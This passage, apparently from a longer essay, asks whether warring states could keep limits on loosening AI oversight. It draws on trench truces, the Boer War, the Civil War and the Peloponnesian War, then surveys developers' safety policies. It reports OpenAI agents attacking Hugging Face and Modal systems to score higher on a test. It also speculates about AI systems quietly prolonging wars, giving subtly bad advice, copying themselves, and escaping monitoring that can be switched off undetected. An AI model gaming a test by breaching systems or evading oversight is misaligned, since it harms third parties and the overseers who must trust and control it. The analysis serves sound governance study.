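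The human chain of command could therefore be a second safeguard for a cap on concessions, separate from the enemy's threats, but a concession could remove it. Hitler needed engineers to lay charges and regional officials to pass on his instructions, and each of them had a chance to delay. A leader who had given an AI system direct authority over weapons would need fewer people to cooperate, so the leader's own short horizon would matter much more.

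### Truces between the trenches

On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers on both sides often avoided killing each other between major battles. In some places snipers left certain areas alone, or observed an hour each morning for "private business". Gunners often spared the roads that brought up food, although they could easily have shelled them. These truces lasted from a few minutes to several months, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*.

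In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod explains the informal truces between First World War trenches as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' letters and diaries. The players were battalions of about 1,000 men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each had a reason to weaken the other, because a major battle might come to their sector later. But they stayed in the same place for long periods, so each could retaliate if attacked.

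Soldiers deliberately showed that they could retaliate. German snipers fired at spots on cottage walls until they had cut a hole, and artillery crews placed a few accurate shots to prove that they could do worse. When one side broke a truce, the other often answered with two or three times as much fire. Some units also learned to attack without doing harm. German guns, for example, fired in such a regular pattern that one British colonel knew to the minute where the next shell would land.

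Soldiers on both sides in quiet sectors of the trenches thought neither army meant to advance there, so more shelling would only kill equal numbers of each. But Allied commanders welcomed equal losses because they expected Germany to run out of men first. All the high commands feared that truces would weaken their men's will to fight.

The rotation of troops accidentally tested the last-round argument. About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another that had been resting behind it. Its last day in the line was therefore a kind of known last round, because other men would suffer any retaliation that followed. If the soldiers had reasoned strictly by backward induction, the truces would have ended on the first day. They survived because departing soldiers explained the understandings to their replacements, and probably also because a battalion could expect to return.

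Commanders easily stopped open fraternisation by court-martialling soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Silent truces were much harder to stop, because a senior officer could not tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

Axelrod argues that raids ended the truces. Headquarters ordered groups of 10 to 200 men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture soldiers. Nobody could fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. The raided side could not know whether more attacks would follow, and headquarters could order retaliatory raids of any size. Soldiers who had lost friends also came to see revenge as a duty. The truces broke down because the battalions lost control over their own choices, not because defeat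 was close or the war was about to end.

Critics doubt that trench warfare was a prisoner's dilemma. An article for the politics site Good Authority argues that Axelrod misapplied game theory, and the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same argument in a 1986 review. If killing a few enemy soldiers on an ordinary day made a battalion no safer, its men had no temptation to resist, and we can learn little from the truces about limits that a side would gain by breaking. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that snipers and gunners sometimes attacked and the other side retaliated, yet the exchanges did not escalate. Seiyama thinks this contradicts the idea that both sides were simply following tit-for-tat. Axelrod's explanation is that many shots missed, so each round of revenge tended to be smaller than the one before.

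Whatever kept the soldiers from shooting, their restraint collapsed because their superiors gave an order and could check that it was obeyed, which left the soldiers no choice. A cap on concessions could fail in the same way if it rested on officers' habits rather than on a decision by their governments. For example, if officers on both sides quietly kept reviewing every target that an AI system proposed, a government could end the practice without mentioning oversight by setting a daily quota of strikes that officers could meet only by approving targets unread.

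British commanders did something similar by accident when they introduced raids to show their French allies that Britain was doing its share of the fighting. They were already trying to suppress the truces by other means, but did not intend the raids for that purpose.

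## Case histories: enlisting a feared third party

A cap on concessions would limit what enemies offer to a party that, unlike poison gas or submarines, may have interests of its own. Its closest precedents are wars in which one or both sides had reason to avoid strengthening a third party whose help they could have used. That third party was the Black majority in the South African War of 1899–1902, the enslaved population in the American Civil War, and the Persian Empire in the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta.

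Enslaved and colonised people had a right to the freedom, land and arms that their rulers sometimes offered them, and their rulers feared losing power they should never have had. The comparison with AI systems concerns only the rivals' incentives.

### A "white man's war" in South Africa

The war set Britain against two republics governed by Boers, the descendants of Dutch-speaking settlers. *The Myth of the White Man's War* (Mongalo, 1996) cites figures from two Dutch military attachés that add up to 885,000 Black and 367,000 white people in the republics. Each side expected to rule this Black majority after the war, so neither much wanted to give it weapons and military experience. The government of the Cape Colony, a British territory next to the republics, thought that arming Africans would have a bad effect on the African population. According to the writer Plaut, the British government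 agreed.

*Myth of a white man's war* (Warwick, 1983) describes a tacit agreement that Black people would take part in the war only as non-combatants, and notes that historians long assumed it had lasted throughout the war. As late as 1971, the *Oxford History of South Africa* stated that both sides had used Africans only as unarmed servants and scouts, with some guards on the British side.

Officials began to relax the limit almost at once. The Cape's prime minister, W. P. Schreiner, firmly opposed any African participation until Boer attacks threatened the colony. He then let forces in the Transkei, in the east, defend their own districts against invasion. Alfred Milner, the British High Commissioner, wrote that officials should not arm Africans "until absolutely necessary", but that he could say no more without interfering with the official on the spot. This left the decision to the officials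 who felt most threatened. By December 1899, about two months into the war, magistrates were raising African levies all along the borders.

Colonel Baden-Powell, the British commander in besieged Mafeking, faced the same pressure. He ran short of troops and armed 300 Africans to hold part of the perimeter. The Boer general Cronjé wrote to him angrily, asking him to disarm them "even if it costs you the loss of Mafeking". Cronjé was asking his enemy to accept defeat rather than break the limit on arming Africans, and offered nothing in return.

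The Africans around Mafeking had never relied on the limit. Before the war, Barolong leaders asked the local magistrate what they should do if the Boers outnumbered and shot the white soldiers protecting the Barolong. One leader, who had a bullet scar from an earlier war with the Boers, said he already had a rifle and needed only ammunition. An understanding between two enemies does not bind a third party that expects to suffer from their war.

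The Boers also broke the limit. In February 1900 an officer told the British general Redvers Buller that most men at the front knew armed Africans were fighting with the Boers. Many Boers brought African or mixed-race retainers with them. Prisoners told the British that these men only dug trenches and drove oxen, but British officers were sure that some regularly used rifles. The Boer general Jan Smuts admitted to only one case, at Mafeking, and blamed it on an incompetent officer who acted without his government's knowledge.

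### The winning side armed the most

The British, who were winning, committed the largest breach. Lord Kitchener took command of their forces at the end of 1900, after the Boers had turned to guerrilla warfare. He used Black soldiers as scouts, guides, despatch riders and guards along his lines of blockhouses (small forts that restricted the guerrillas' movements). When the war minister asked how many he had armed, Kitchener avoided the question. When the minister pressed him, he gave a figure of 10,053.

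Plaut, who takes this number from the historian Bill Nasson, thinks it is far too low. In the Cape alone, Nasson counts another 5,000 to 6,000 town guards, most of them men of mixed race. By some estimates, up to 30,000 Africans fought on the British side. No similar total exists for the Boers, but they had no comparable chain of guard posts to staff, as Kitchener did.

Local records suggest how a commander could lose count, or claim to have. Nasson's *These Natives Think This War to Be Their Own* describes how the Methodist mission station of Leliefontein, in the north-west of the Cape, supplied 275 armed auxiliaries and 180 mule drivers for a single convoy route. The roles also overlapped. A labourer could become a scout, and a scout who carried a rifle for protection was hard to tell from a soldier. Each side could therefore continue to claim that it had kept to the limit.

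The limit still had some effect. In October 1900 Abraham Esau, a blacksmith in the Cape town of Calvinia, offered to raise a Black town guard. Colonial officials refused, because they did not want to alienate white settlers by giving military authority to Africans who had organised themselves. Esau instead set up a network of informers for the British army. Boer guerrillas occupied the town in January, flogged him in public on at least three days, and shot him on 5 February 1901.

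Retaliation of this kind was common, but it did not protect the limit. The Boer general Christiaan de Wet told Kitchener that he had ordered his officers to shoot armed Africans and African spies. Those killings made service with the British more dangerous for Africans but did the British army little harm. The Boers also could not respond by arming Africans on the same scale, since far fewer were willing to fight for them.

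In January 1902, four months before the war ended, the Boer commander Manie Maritz rode into the station at Leliefontein with a guerrilla force. He threatened to kill anyone who helped the British, and promised land and cattle to those who joined the Boers. The offer came very late, after his allies had spent more than a year flogging and shooting the station's scouts. The crowd pelted two of his men with fruit, and seven residents and thirty guerrillas died in the fighting that followed. Maritz came back with a larger force and destroyed the settlement.

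Britain easily withdrew its concessions. Many Africans in the Transvaal expected a British victory to bring them equal treatment and the return of land the Boers had taken. Some moved onto deserted farms, and British troops and police evicted them. Britain needed a settlement with the white population it had barely defeated, and the two former enemies reached one that harmed the Africans.

### The Confederacy's late offer

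By the start of 1864 the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that had left the United States, was losing the Civil War. On 2 January Patrick Cleburne, an Irish-born major general, read his fellow commanders a written proposal that he and thirteen other officers had signed. Cleburne warned in *Patrick Cleburne's Proposal to Arm Slaves* that the Confederacy had lost over a third of its territory and had only one source of new soldiers, the white men not yet in the army. The Union could draw on its own population, Europeans and escaped slaves. President Lincoln had announced that 100,000 Black soldiers were already in training.

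Cleburne proposed to immediately train a large reserve of slaves, and to guarantee freedom "within a reasonable time" to every slave who stayed loyal. He did not think the army could have the soldiers without emancipation. He wrote that slaves were already dangerous because they gave the Union information, and that they would be a thousand times more dangerous with weapons and training. The Confederacy would have to remove their reason to turn on it. He also thought it could make a better offer than the Union by freeing a man's wife and children too, where they already lived.

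Similar ideas had circulated for some time. The Alabama legislature had asked the Confederate government in 1863 to enlist slaves, and a Mississippi newspaper had been willing to give up slavery if it stood in the way of independence, according to Civil War Months' *Cleburne Proposes Black Recruitment* (2024). But most white Southerners did not separate independence from slavery. General W. H. T. Walker thought the memorial bordered on treason and sent a copy to President Jefferson Davis on 12 January, according to The Reconstruction Era's *Pat Cleburne*. Davis ordered the army to keep the memorial quiet.

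The government preferred a smaller step. Davis wanted Black workers to replace the white soldiers serving as wagon drivers, nurses and cooks. Three days after Cleburne's meeting, the Confederate House had a bill before it to employ free Black people and slaves in the army "in certain capacities", reproduced in UNC Libraries' *5 January 1864* (2014). This would free some white men to fight without arming Black people.

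Robert E. Lee, the Confederacy's most respected general, backed enlisting slaves in January 1865. The Confederate Congress agreed in March, a few weeks before Lee surrendered. The law left a recruit's legal status to his owner and his state, so it offered much less than Cleburne had proposed. Few men enlisted and none saw combat, according to a historical marker quoted in Civil War Librarian's *Cleburne's Proposal to Arm Slaves* (2011). Nearly 200,000 African Americans served in the Union's forces.

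### Why near-certain defeat was not enough

Desperation alone was not enough to make the Confederacy arm slaves. Its leaders held back even in 1864 because the concession came so close to giving up what they were fighting for. Jacobson (2014), in *Major General Patrick Cleburne and the Proposal to Arm Slaves*, writes that the episode taught Cleburne how far many in the high command would go to defend slavery.

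A worsening war need not change such a leader's mind. Suppose he values independence with slavery at 100 and defeat at 0, and Black soldiers would raise the chance of independence from 10% to 40%, as the AI system's help did for the losing faction in the earlier example. Refusing is worth 10. Accepting is worth 40% of the value he places on independence without slavery, so he refuses if that value is less than 25. If the war then goes badly and the chances fall to 1% without the soldiers and 4% with them, the break-even point is still 25, because it depends only on the ratio between the two chances.

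The result changes if defeat is worse than failing to win. If defeat is worth −50 and the chances are again 10% and 40%, refusing is worth −35, while accepting is worth −30 even to a leader who places no value on independence without slavery. Much of Cleburne's memorial reads like an attempt to move his readers from the first case to the second. He described subjugation at length, including the loss of land, liberty and slaves, and asked his readers to assume that a patriot would rather lose slavery than independence.

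Delay also made the offer less useful. Cleburne warned that training would take long and that the concession "may come too late". As the Union advanced, slavery was collapsing anyway, so the Confederacy had less to lose by giving it up, but new soldiers also had less time to affect the war. By the time Congress acted, the Confederacy was sacrificing little and the concession was nearly useless.

The Union faced a very different choice because it did not need slavery to survive. Each slave who left a plantation to join its army weakened the Confederate economy and strengthened the Union. The Union, the stronger side, therefore enlisted Black soldiers first and in far larger numbers. The Confederacy did not quickly follow, contrary to what a theory of retaliation in kind would predict. Its leaders were not holding back in 1864 in the hope that the Union would do the same.

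### Persian money in the Peloponnesian War

When Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, older Greeks could still remember fighting off Persian invasion. Sparta claimed to be liberating the Greeks from Athenian rule. Both cities had reason to keep Persia out, but neither made it a firm rule. Livius' *Thucydides on Aneristus and Nicolaus* recounts how a Peloponnesian embassy set out in 430 BC to ask the King of Persia for money and an alliance. The Athenians had it seized on the road. Some years later they captured a letter in which the King complained that Sparta had sent him many envoys but no two told the same story.

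The bargain came only after Athens lost a fleet and an army in Sicily in 413 BC. The Athenians were short of ships, money and crews, and began to despair. The Spartans expected their allies to join them in great strength in the spring, and resolved to commit fully to the war because victory would leave them supreme in Greece. The main source is Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, which is available in full on Project Gutenberg in Richard Crawley's translation.

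Persia's western governors, called satraps, also saw an opportunity. The King had demanded tribute that one of them, Tissaphernes, could not collect from the Greek cities in his province while Athens protected them. Tissaphernes invited the Spartans in and promised to maintain their army. Pharnabazus, the satrap to the north, sent envoys with his own offer, and the two delegations competed at Sparta for the same fleet.

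Sparta chose Tissaphernes. Under the first treaty, made in the summer of 412 BC, the King was to have every land and city that he held or his ancestors had held. Sparta and the King would fight Athens together, and neither would make peace alone. A second treaty restated the territorial claim in milder terms and required the King to pay for any troops he summoned.

Lichas, a Spartan commissioner sent to review the arrangements, objected to the treaties. Persian kings had once occupied much of mainland Greece, so he read the treaties as giving Persia the islands, Thessaly and everything as far as Boeotia. He complained that Sparta would give the Greeks "instead of liberty a Median master", meaning a Persian one. He said Sparta did not want pay on such terms, and Tissaphernes left in a rage.

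For a while the Spartans tried to do without him. They took 94 ships to Rhodes, raised 32 talents there, and then left the fleet on shore for 80 days. Early in 411 BC they signed a third treaty. It recognized the King's claim only to his country in Asia, which still included many Greek cities, and promised pay for the Spartan ships until his own fleet arrived. After that, further pay would be a loan. According to *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, Lichas came to think it wise to stay on good terms with the King while the war lasted. His protest had improved the terms, but Sparta had not found another way to pay its crews.

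### Athens makes its own bid

Alcibiades, an Athenian general who had gone over to Sparta, fell out with the Spartans and became an adviser to the Persian satrap Tissaphernes. He told Tissaphernes not to hurry to end the war, because if one Greek power controlled both land and sea, the King would have nobody to call on against it and might have to fight it himself. According to Thucydides, Alcibiades said it would be cheapest "to let the Hellenes wear each other out", with no risk to Persia.

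Tissaphernes mostly followed this advice. He had paid the Spartan fleet's sailors a drachma a day for a month, but he now cut this to about half and paid irregularly. He also kept the fleet from fighting by pretending that Phoenician ships would soon arrive to help it. He signed the third treaty partly because he feared that unpaid crews would lose to Athens or start plundering his province. He wanted to keep the sides equal, so he gave more help whenever his ally looked too weak.

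Alcibiades also wanted to go home, and offered to win Persia over to Athens if the Athenians gave up democracy, so that the King could trust them. An envoy named Pisander put the offer to the Athenian assembly. He took his opponents aside one by one and asked whether they saw any other way to save the city, now that the enemy had as many ships as Athens and Persian money too. None of them did. He said the form of government mattered less than survival, "as we can always change afterwards whatever we do not like". The people hated the idea, but they were frightened and gave way.

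Phrynichus, one of the generals, had seen through the plan. He argued that the King had no reason to side with Athenians he distrusted when he could befriend the Spartans, and that Alcibiades cared only about his own return. When the Athenian envoys met Tissaphernes, Alcibiades spoke for him and kept demanding more. The envoys agreed to give up all of Ionia (the Greek coast of Asia Minor) and then the nearby islands. At the third meeting, Alcibiades demanded that the King be free to sail as many warships as he liked along his own coast. Thucydides says that the Athenians refused and left in anger. Thucydides thought that Tissaphernes had not wanted a deal and that Alcibiades was hiding his lack of influence.

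Even when desperate, Athens would give up territory but would not accept a Persian fleet in the waters on which its safety depended. Pisander's allies in Athens went ahead without Persia. They murdered opponents, frightened the assembly into voting away the democracy, and put a council of four hundred in charge. Athens had now given up its democracy, a large part of what it was supposed to exchange for Persian help, without receiving any of that help. The fleet at Samos refused to accept the new government, and the Four Hundred soon fell.

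Sparta won the war in 404 BC, but its concession to Persia proved much harder to reverse. It later fought Persia over the Greek cities in Asia Minor, then in about 386 BC accepted a general peace on the King's terms, which gave him the cities in Asia (Xenophon, in *Xenophon in Seven Volumes*). The Athenian writer Isocrates complained in a speech (available from Perseus) that Greeks now sailed to the King as if to a master and hoped for rescue from a man who would gladly destroy both Athens and Sparta. Isocrates was trying to rouse the Greeks against Persia and had reason to exaggerate. The historian Rung argues that the King regulated Greek affairs only formally, while Sparta, Athens and Thebes used him in their struggles with one another. On either view, the Greek cities in Asia had lost their independence.

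### Who broke the limit, and what it cost

| | South Africa | American Civil War | Peloponnesian War |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to act | Both sides, early | The Union | Sparta |
| Its position | Britain, which armed the most, was winning by then | Stronger | Gaining after Sicily |
| The losing side's offer | Land and cattle, four months before the end | Enlistment, weeks before the end | Territory and democracy, about seven years before the end |
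| Main concession | Arms and paid work | Arms and freedom | Greek cities in Asia |
| Could the giver take it back? | Largely | No, slavery ended | Sparta tried and failed |

No side facing final defeat clearly broke the limit first in any of these wars. In South Africa, local emergencies at Mafeking and on the Cape's borders weakened it, but Britain as a whole was never close to defeat. These cases suggest that a cap on concessions could fail because a winning side wants to finish the war sooner or use fewer of its own soldiers, though three wars are too few to show how often this happens. The Spartan case also partly fits the last-round argument, because many Greeks thought after Sicily that the war would be short, which made any later harm from Persian help seem easier to put off.

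The losing sides' offers all failed for related reasons. When Maritz, the Confederate Congress and Pisander made them, the other side already had a relationship with the third party. The people of Leliefontein had been working for Britain for over a year, and Persia was already paying Sparta. If a side waits until it is desperate, its enemy may already have made a better offer, or nobody may believe its promises.

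Who stood to lose also mattered. Slaveholders would have lost their own property under Cleburne's plan, and many of them helped to govern the Confederacy, whereas Sparta gave away other people's cities. Cleburne's plan contradicted the purpose of the Confederacy, and Sparta's treaties likewise contradicted its promise to liberate the Greeks, but Sparta signed three of them in about a year.

### Where an AI system is different

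Loosening oversight of an AI system would be more like Sparta's choice than the Confederacy's. Few states go to war to preserve oversight of their software, and no powerful class would lose its property if that oversight ended. The danger would be spread over many people, including those in neutral countries who have no say. Leaders might therefore give up oversight much sooner than the Confederacy gave up slavery.

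They could also do it faster. Cleburne worried that recruits would need months of training, and that delay made the law of March 1865 almost worthless. A government could remove a human approval step from a targeting system in a day and launch more strikes by the next morning. Even the last week of a war would not be too late to do this, so the failure of past last-minute offers is weak reassurance.

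The rivals in these wars knew roughly what the third party wanted. Enslaved people wanted freedom for themselves and their families, and Tissaphernes wanted his tribute. Cleburne could therefore judge which offer might win lasting loyalty and which would only create a better-armed enemy. A state cannot make the same judgment about an untrusted AI system, because it does not know the system's goals. More computing power might satisfy the system, or might only make it better able to pursue some other goal. The system might also have no goals that conflict with those of its users, in which case the concession would raise the risk of mistakes but would not strengthen a hidden rival.

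Persia gained from keeping both sides in the war, which makes it the most worrying precedent if an AI system does have such goals. Thucydides says Tissaphernes' reluctance was too plain to be mistaken. The Spartans could count their pay and see that no Phoenician fleet had come. Slightly poor military advice from an AI would be much harder to detect. If both enemies used copies of the same model, the copies might each favour a longer war without communicating. This is speculation, but if it happened, neither government would learn much about it by checking only its own losses.

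An AI system begins in a weaker position than Persia, which had its own army, treasury and territory, because it runs on computers that people own and can switch off. Its position is closer to that of the 10,053 Africans whom Britain armed, since Britain still had the force to withdraw what it had seemed to promise them. Unlike those soldiers, though, an AI system with enough access to outside networks might be able to copy itself. Two enemies that had both loosened oversight could agree to restore it when they made peace, and would have a much better reason to agree than Britain and the Boers had. But they could carry out that agreement only if each still controlled every copy of its own system.

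## AI oversight today: conditional promises and ways to make them last

No rival states have announced a limit on what they will concede to AI systems. The nearest equivalents in 2026 are the safety policies of the leading AI developers and two brief pledges between the United States and China. The developers wrote these policies for commercial competition rather than war, but some of the promises in them already depend on what competitors do.

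### Promises with a way out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for its most dangerous models. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

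The framework still applied in 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company used it to classify a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Later that month OpenAI was preparing another framework for safety evidence during training.

The clause may deter carelessness a little, because a developer that drops its safeguards cannot count on being the only one to speed up. But if every developer reserves the same right, the least careful one can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

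Anthropic changed its policy more. In 2023 it committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

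Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up an unconditional promise because it thought others would probably be careless later, much as players who expect a betrayal in round ten stop cooperating in round nine.

Several promises in the new policy depend on competitors. The first two rows below cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress by automating research.

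| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
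| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row most resembles an even war in which one side suspects the other of cheating, and in that case Anthropic leaves its decision open. The second row requires strong evidence about every close competitor. If Anthropic had five close competitors and an independent 90% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have only a 59% chance of getting it about all five.

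The policy does make it harder to use competition as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers pose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. But it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and twice revised its definition of automated research. It had reasons for each change, but rivals would find it hard to rely on a limit that changes this often.

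Google DeepMind also stated in 2025 that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Miles Brundage wrote that year that all three companies had such clauses. In early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor.

### Restraint between companies

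A few months later, OpenAI did slow down on its own. Its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

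This pause is evidence that a company may hold back even when its rivals do not. OpenAI had seen the danger in its own systems and judged the delay worthwhile. But the pause was short and covered only part of the company's work.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each leading developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

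Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Within about a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The exchange resembles Lindgren and Verendel's simulations, in which some players cooperated first and drew others into cooperating. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

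Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The leading company gains the most from a slowdown that keeps everyone in place. Amodei's offer is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Altman's, since OpenAI was behind by Karpf's account.

All of this happened in peacetime. A company can usually make up a two-week delay, but a state at war could lose its capital in that time. Companies can also sue one another, and their employees can sign joint statements or change employers, but enemy armies have none of these ties. There is now some evidence about how AI developers behave when they compete, but almost none about how two states with advanced AI would treat oversight while fighting each other.

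### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is easy to recognise, as a limit between enemies should be, but it is narrow. An AI system could still choose conventional targets, interpret warnings of an attack or advise a president to launch one.

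The affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty. It set up no inspections and no penalty for a breach, and Biden left office two months later, so whether it still holds depends on what each government wants. That may be enough in this case, because a leader has little reason to hand a nuclear launch decision to software, whatever the enemy does, unless the leader fears being killed before giving the order. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two states could keep a limit they were both tempted to break.

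*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a more practical step. During a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House acted to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline can help one government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it does not limit how much freedom either government gives its AI systems. Amodei also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports outside evaluators within the AI industry.

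### Forecasts of AGI and claims of final victory

A cap would be most likely to fail if leaders believed both that AGI was near and that the first state to build it would win permanently.

Leading developers expect rapid change. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". A year earlier, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

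These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it will be. They would still be right even if several countries built AGI within a few months of one another and remained rivals for decades.

Claims of a final victory are harder to find. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gave this as one reason to reject a pause. He clearly thinks the order matters, but the same essay describes a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, which does not sound like a contest with a single winner.

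OpenAI's position is similar. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, but that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold. Such a scheme makes sense only if the contest goes on for many rounds.

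The American government used stronger language in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described a race for global dominance. The rewards it named were the power to set global standards and broad economic and military benefits, all of which a rival could contest later.

Public statements are limited evidence of what leaders believe. A government that expected to win for good would have a reason to keep quiet, because announcing this expectation could provoke its rivals to attack first. And a government losing a war could come to expect a final round that nobody had expected in peacetime.

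### Catching a breach early

Retaliation deters a breach only if it comes soon enough. With the usual monthly payoffs, deterrence depends heavily on how long the enemy takes to retaliate.

| Time before the enemy responds | Lowest monthly discount factor at which the cap can hold |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.06 |
| One month | 0.50 |
| Three months | 0.79 |
| Six months | 0.89 |

If the enemy could respond within a week, a cap could therefore survive even when the war was very likely to end within the month. Slow reporting would help much less. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every three to six months. If reports came only every six months, even the fairly patient government in the earlier examples, with a discount factor of 0.855, would break the cap.

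Placing evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, is a faster method. Constantin reports that Anthropic's version gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An army that switched off similar monitoring could run a fifth more work on the same chips. Its data centres would look the same from outside and use about as much electricity, so only inspectors with access to the software would notice.

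That access is the main obstacle between states. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose doubts about inspections were discussed earlier, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. This could help enforce a ban on AI systems firing weapons, but a clearly labelled military system can still run unsupervised.

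Another proposal is to agree on a common measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A number gives rivals a clear limit to recognise. But perplexity measures a model's ability, not how closely people watch it, and later training can make a model more capable while hardly changing its perplexity.

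Outside inspection is the measure closest to use within companies. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but it describes outside review of its risk reports as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. The United States and China give each other no comparable access, and a state at war would probably treat enemy inspectors as spies. Neutral inspectors might be acceptable if both sides had admitted them before the war.

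### Limits that take time to lift

A human approval step is easy to remove because it usually exists only in software and in orders. Suppose instead that removing it took two months of visible engineering work, and that the enemy could do the same work just as fast. If one state began, the other could start as soon as it noticed, which might leave the first only a few days ahead. This would help even near a known end, when the usual threat of later punishment has gone, because the enemy could respond before the first state gained much from removing the step.

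Developers already apply milder versions of this idea to their own staff. Anthropic's record of its safety plans (2026) includes a 2024 proposal to require several people to authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company's current policy recommends that developers of the most capable systems restrict even their chief executives' ability to bypass the rules. A state could similarly divide the authority to loosen oversight among a general, a judge and an engineer in different places. That would preserve some of the protection Germany had in 1945, when officials who expected to survive obstructed Hitler's demolition order.

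A stronger design would build the limit into the chips, so that a large data centre stopped working unless both governments regularly renewed its licence. But the state would still have the building, the chips and the engineers, so it could prepare a second system without the limit before the war, or replace the people whose approval it needed. A limit that is slow to remove would also be a military risk, because failures would take longer to correct. An enemy who found a way to trigger the limit could disable an army's computers during a battle.

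No such limit existed between rival states in 2026. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). A kill switch would let people stop a dangerous system but would not prevent a government from giving that system more freedom.

### Someone to enforce the cap

When companies in the same country promise restraint, the government can punish those that break the promise. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. A company could then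 slow down knowing that the law required its domestic rivals to do the same.

Until such laws exist, companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that rivals can discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that since then its only guidance offering similar protection for agreed standards covers sustainability. Karpf objects to companies being in charge of regulating themselves at all.

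In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit two existing sets of rules, California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Neither covers what two armies at war may offer an AI system.

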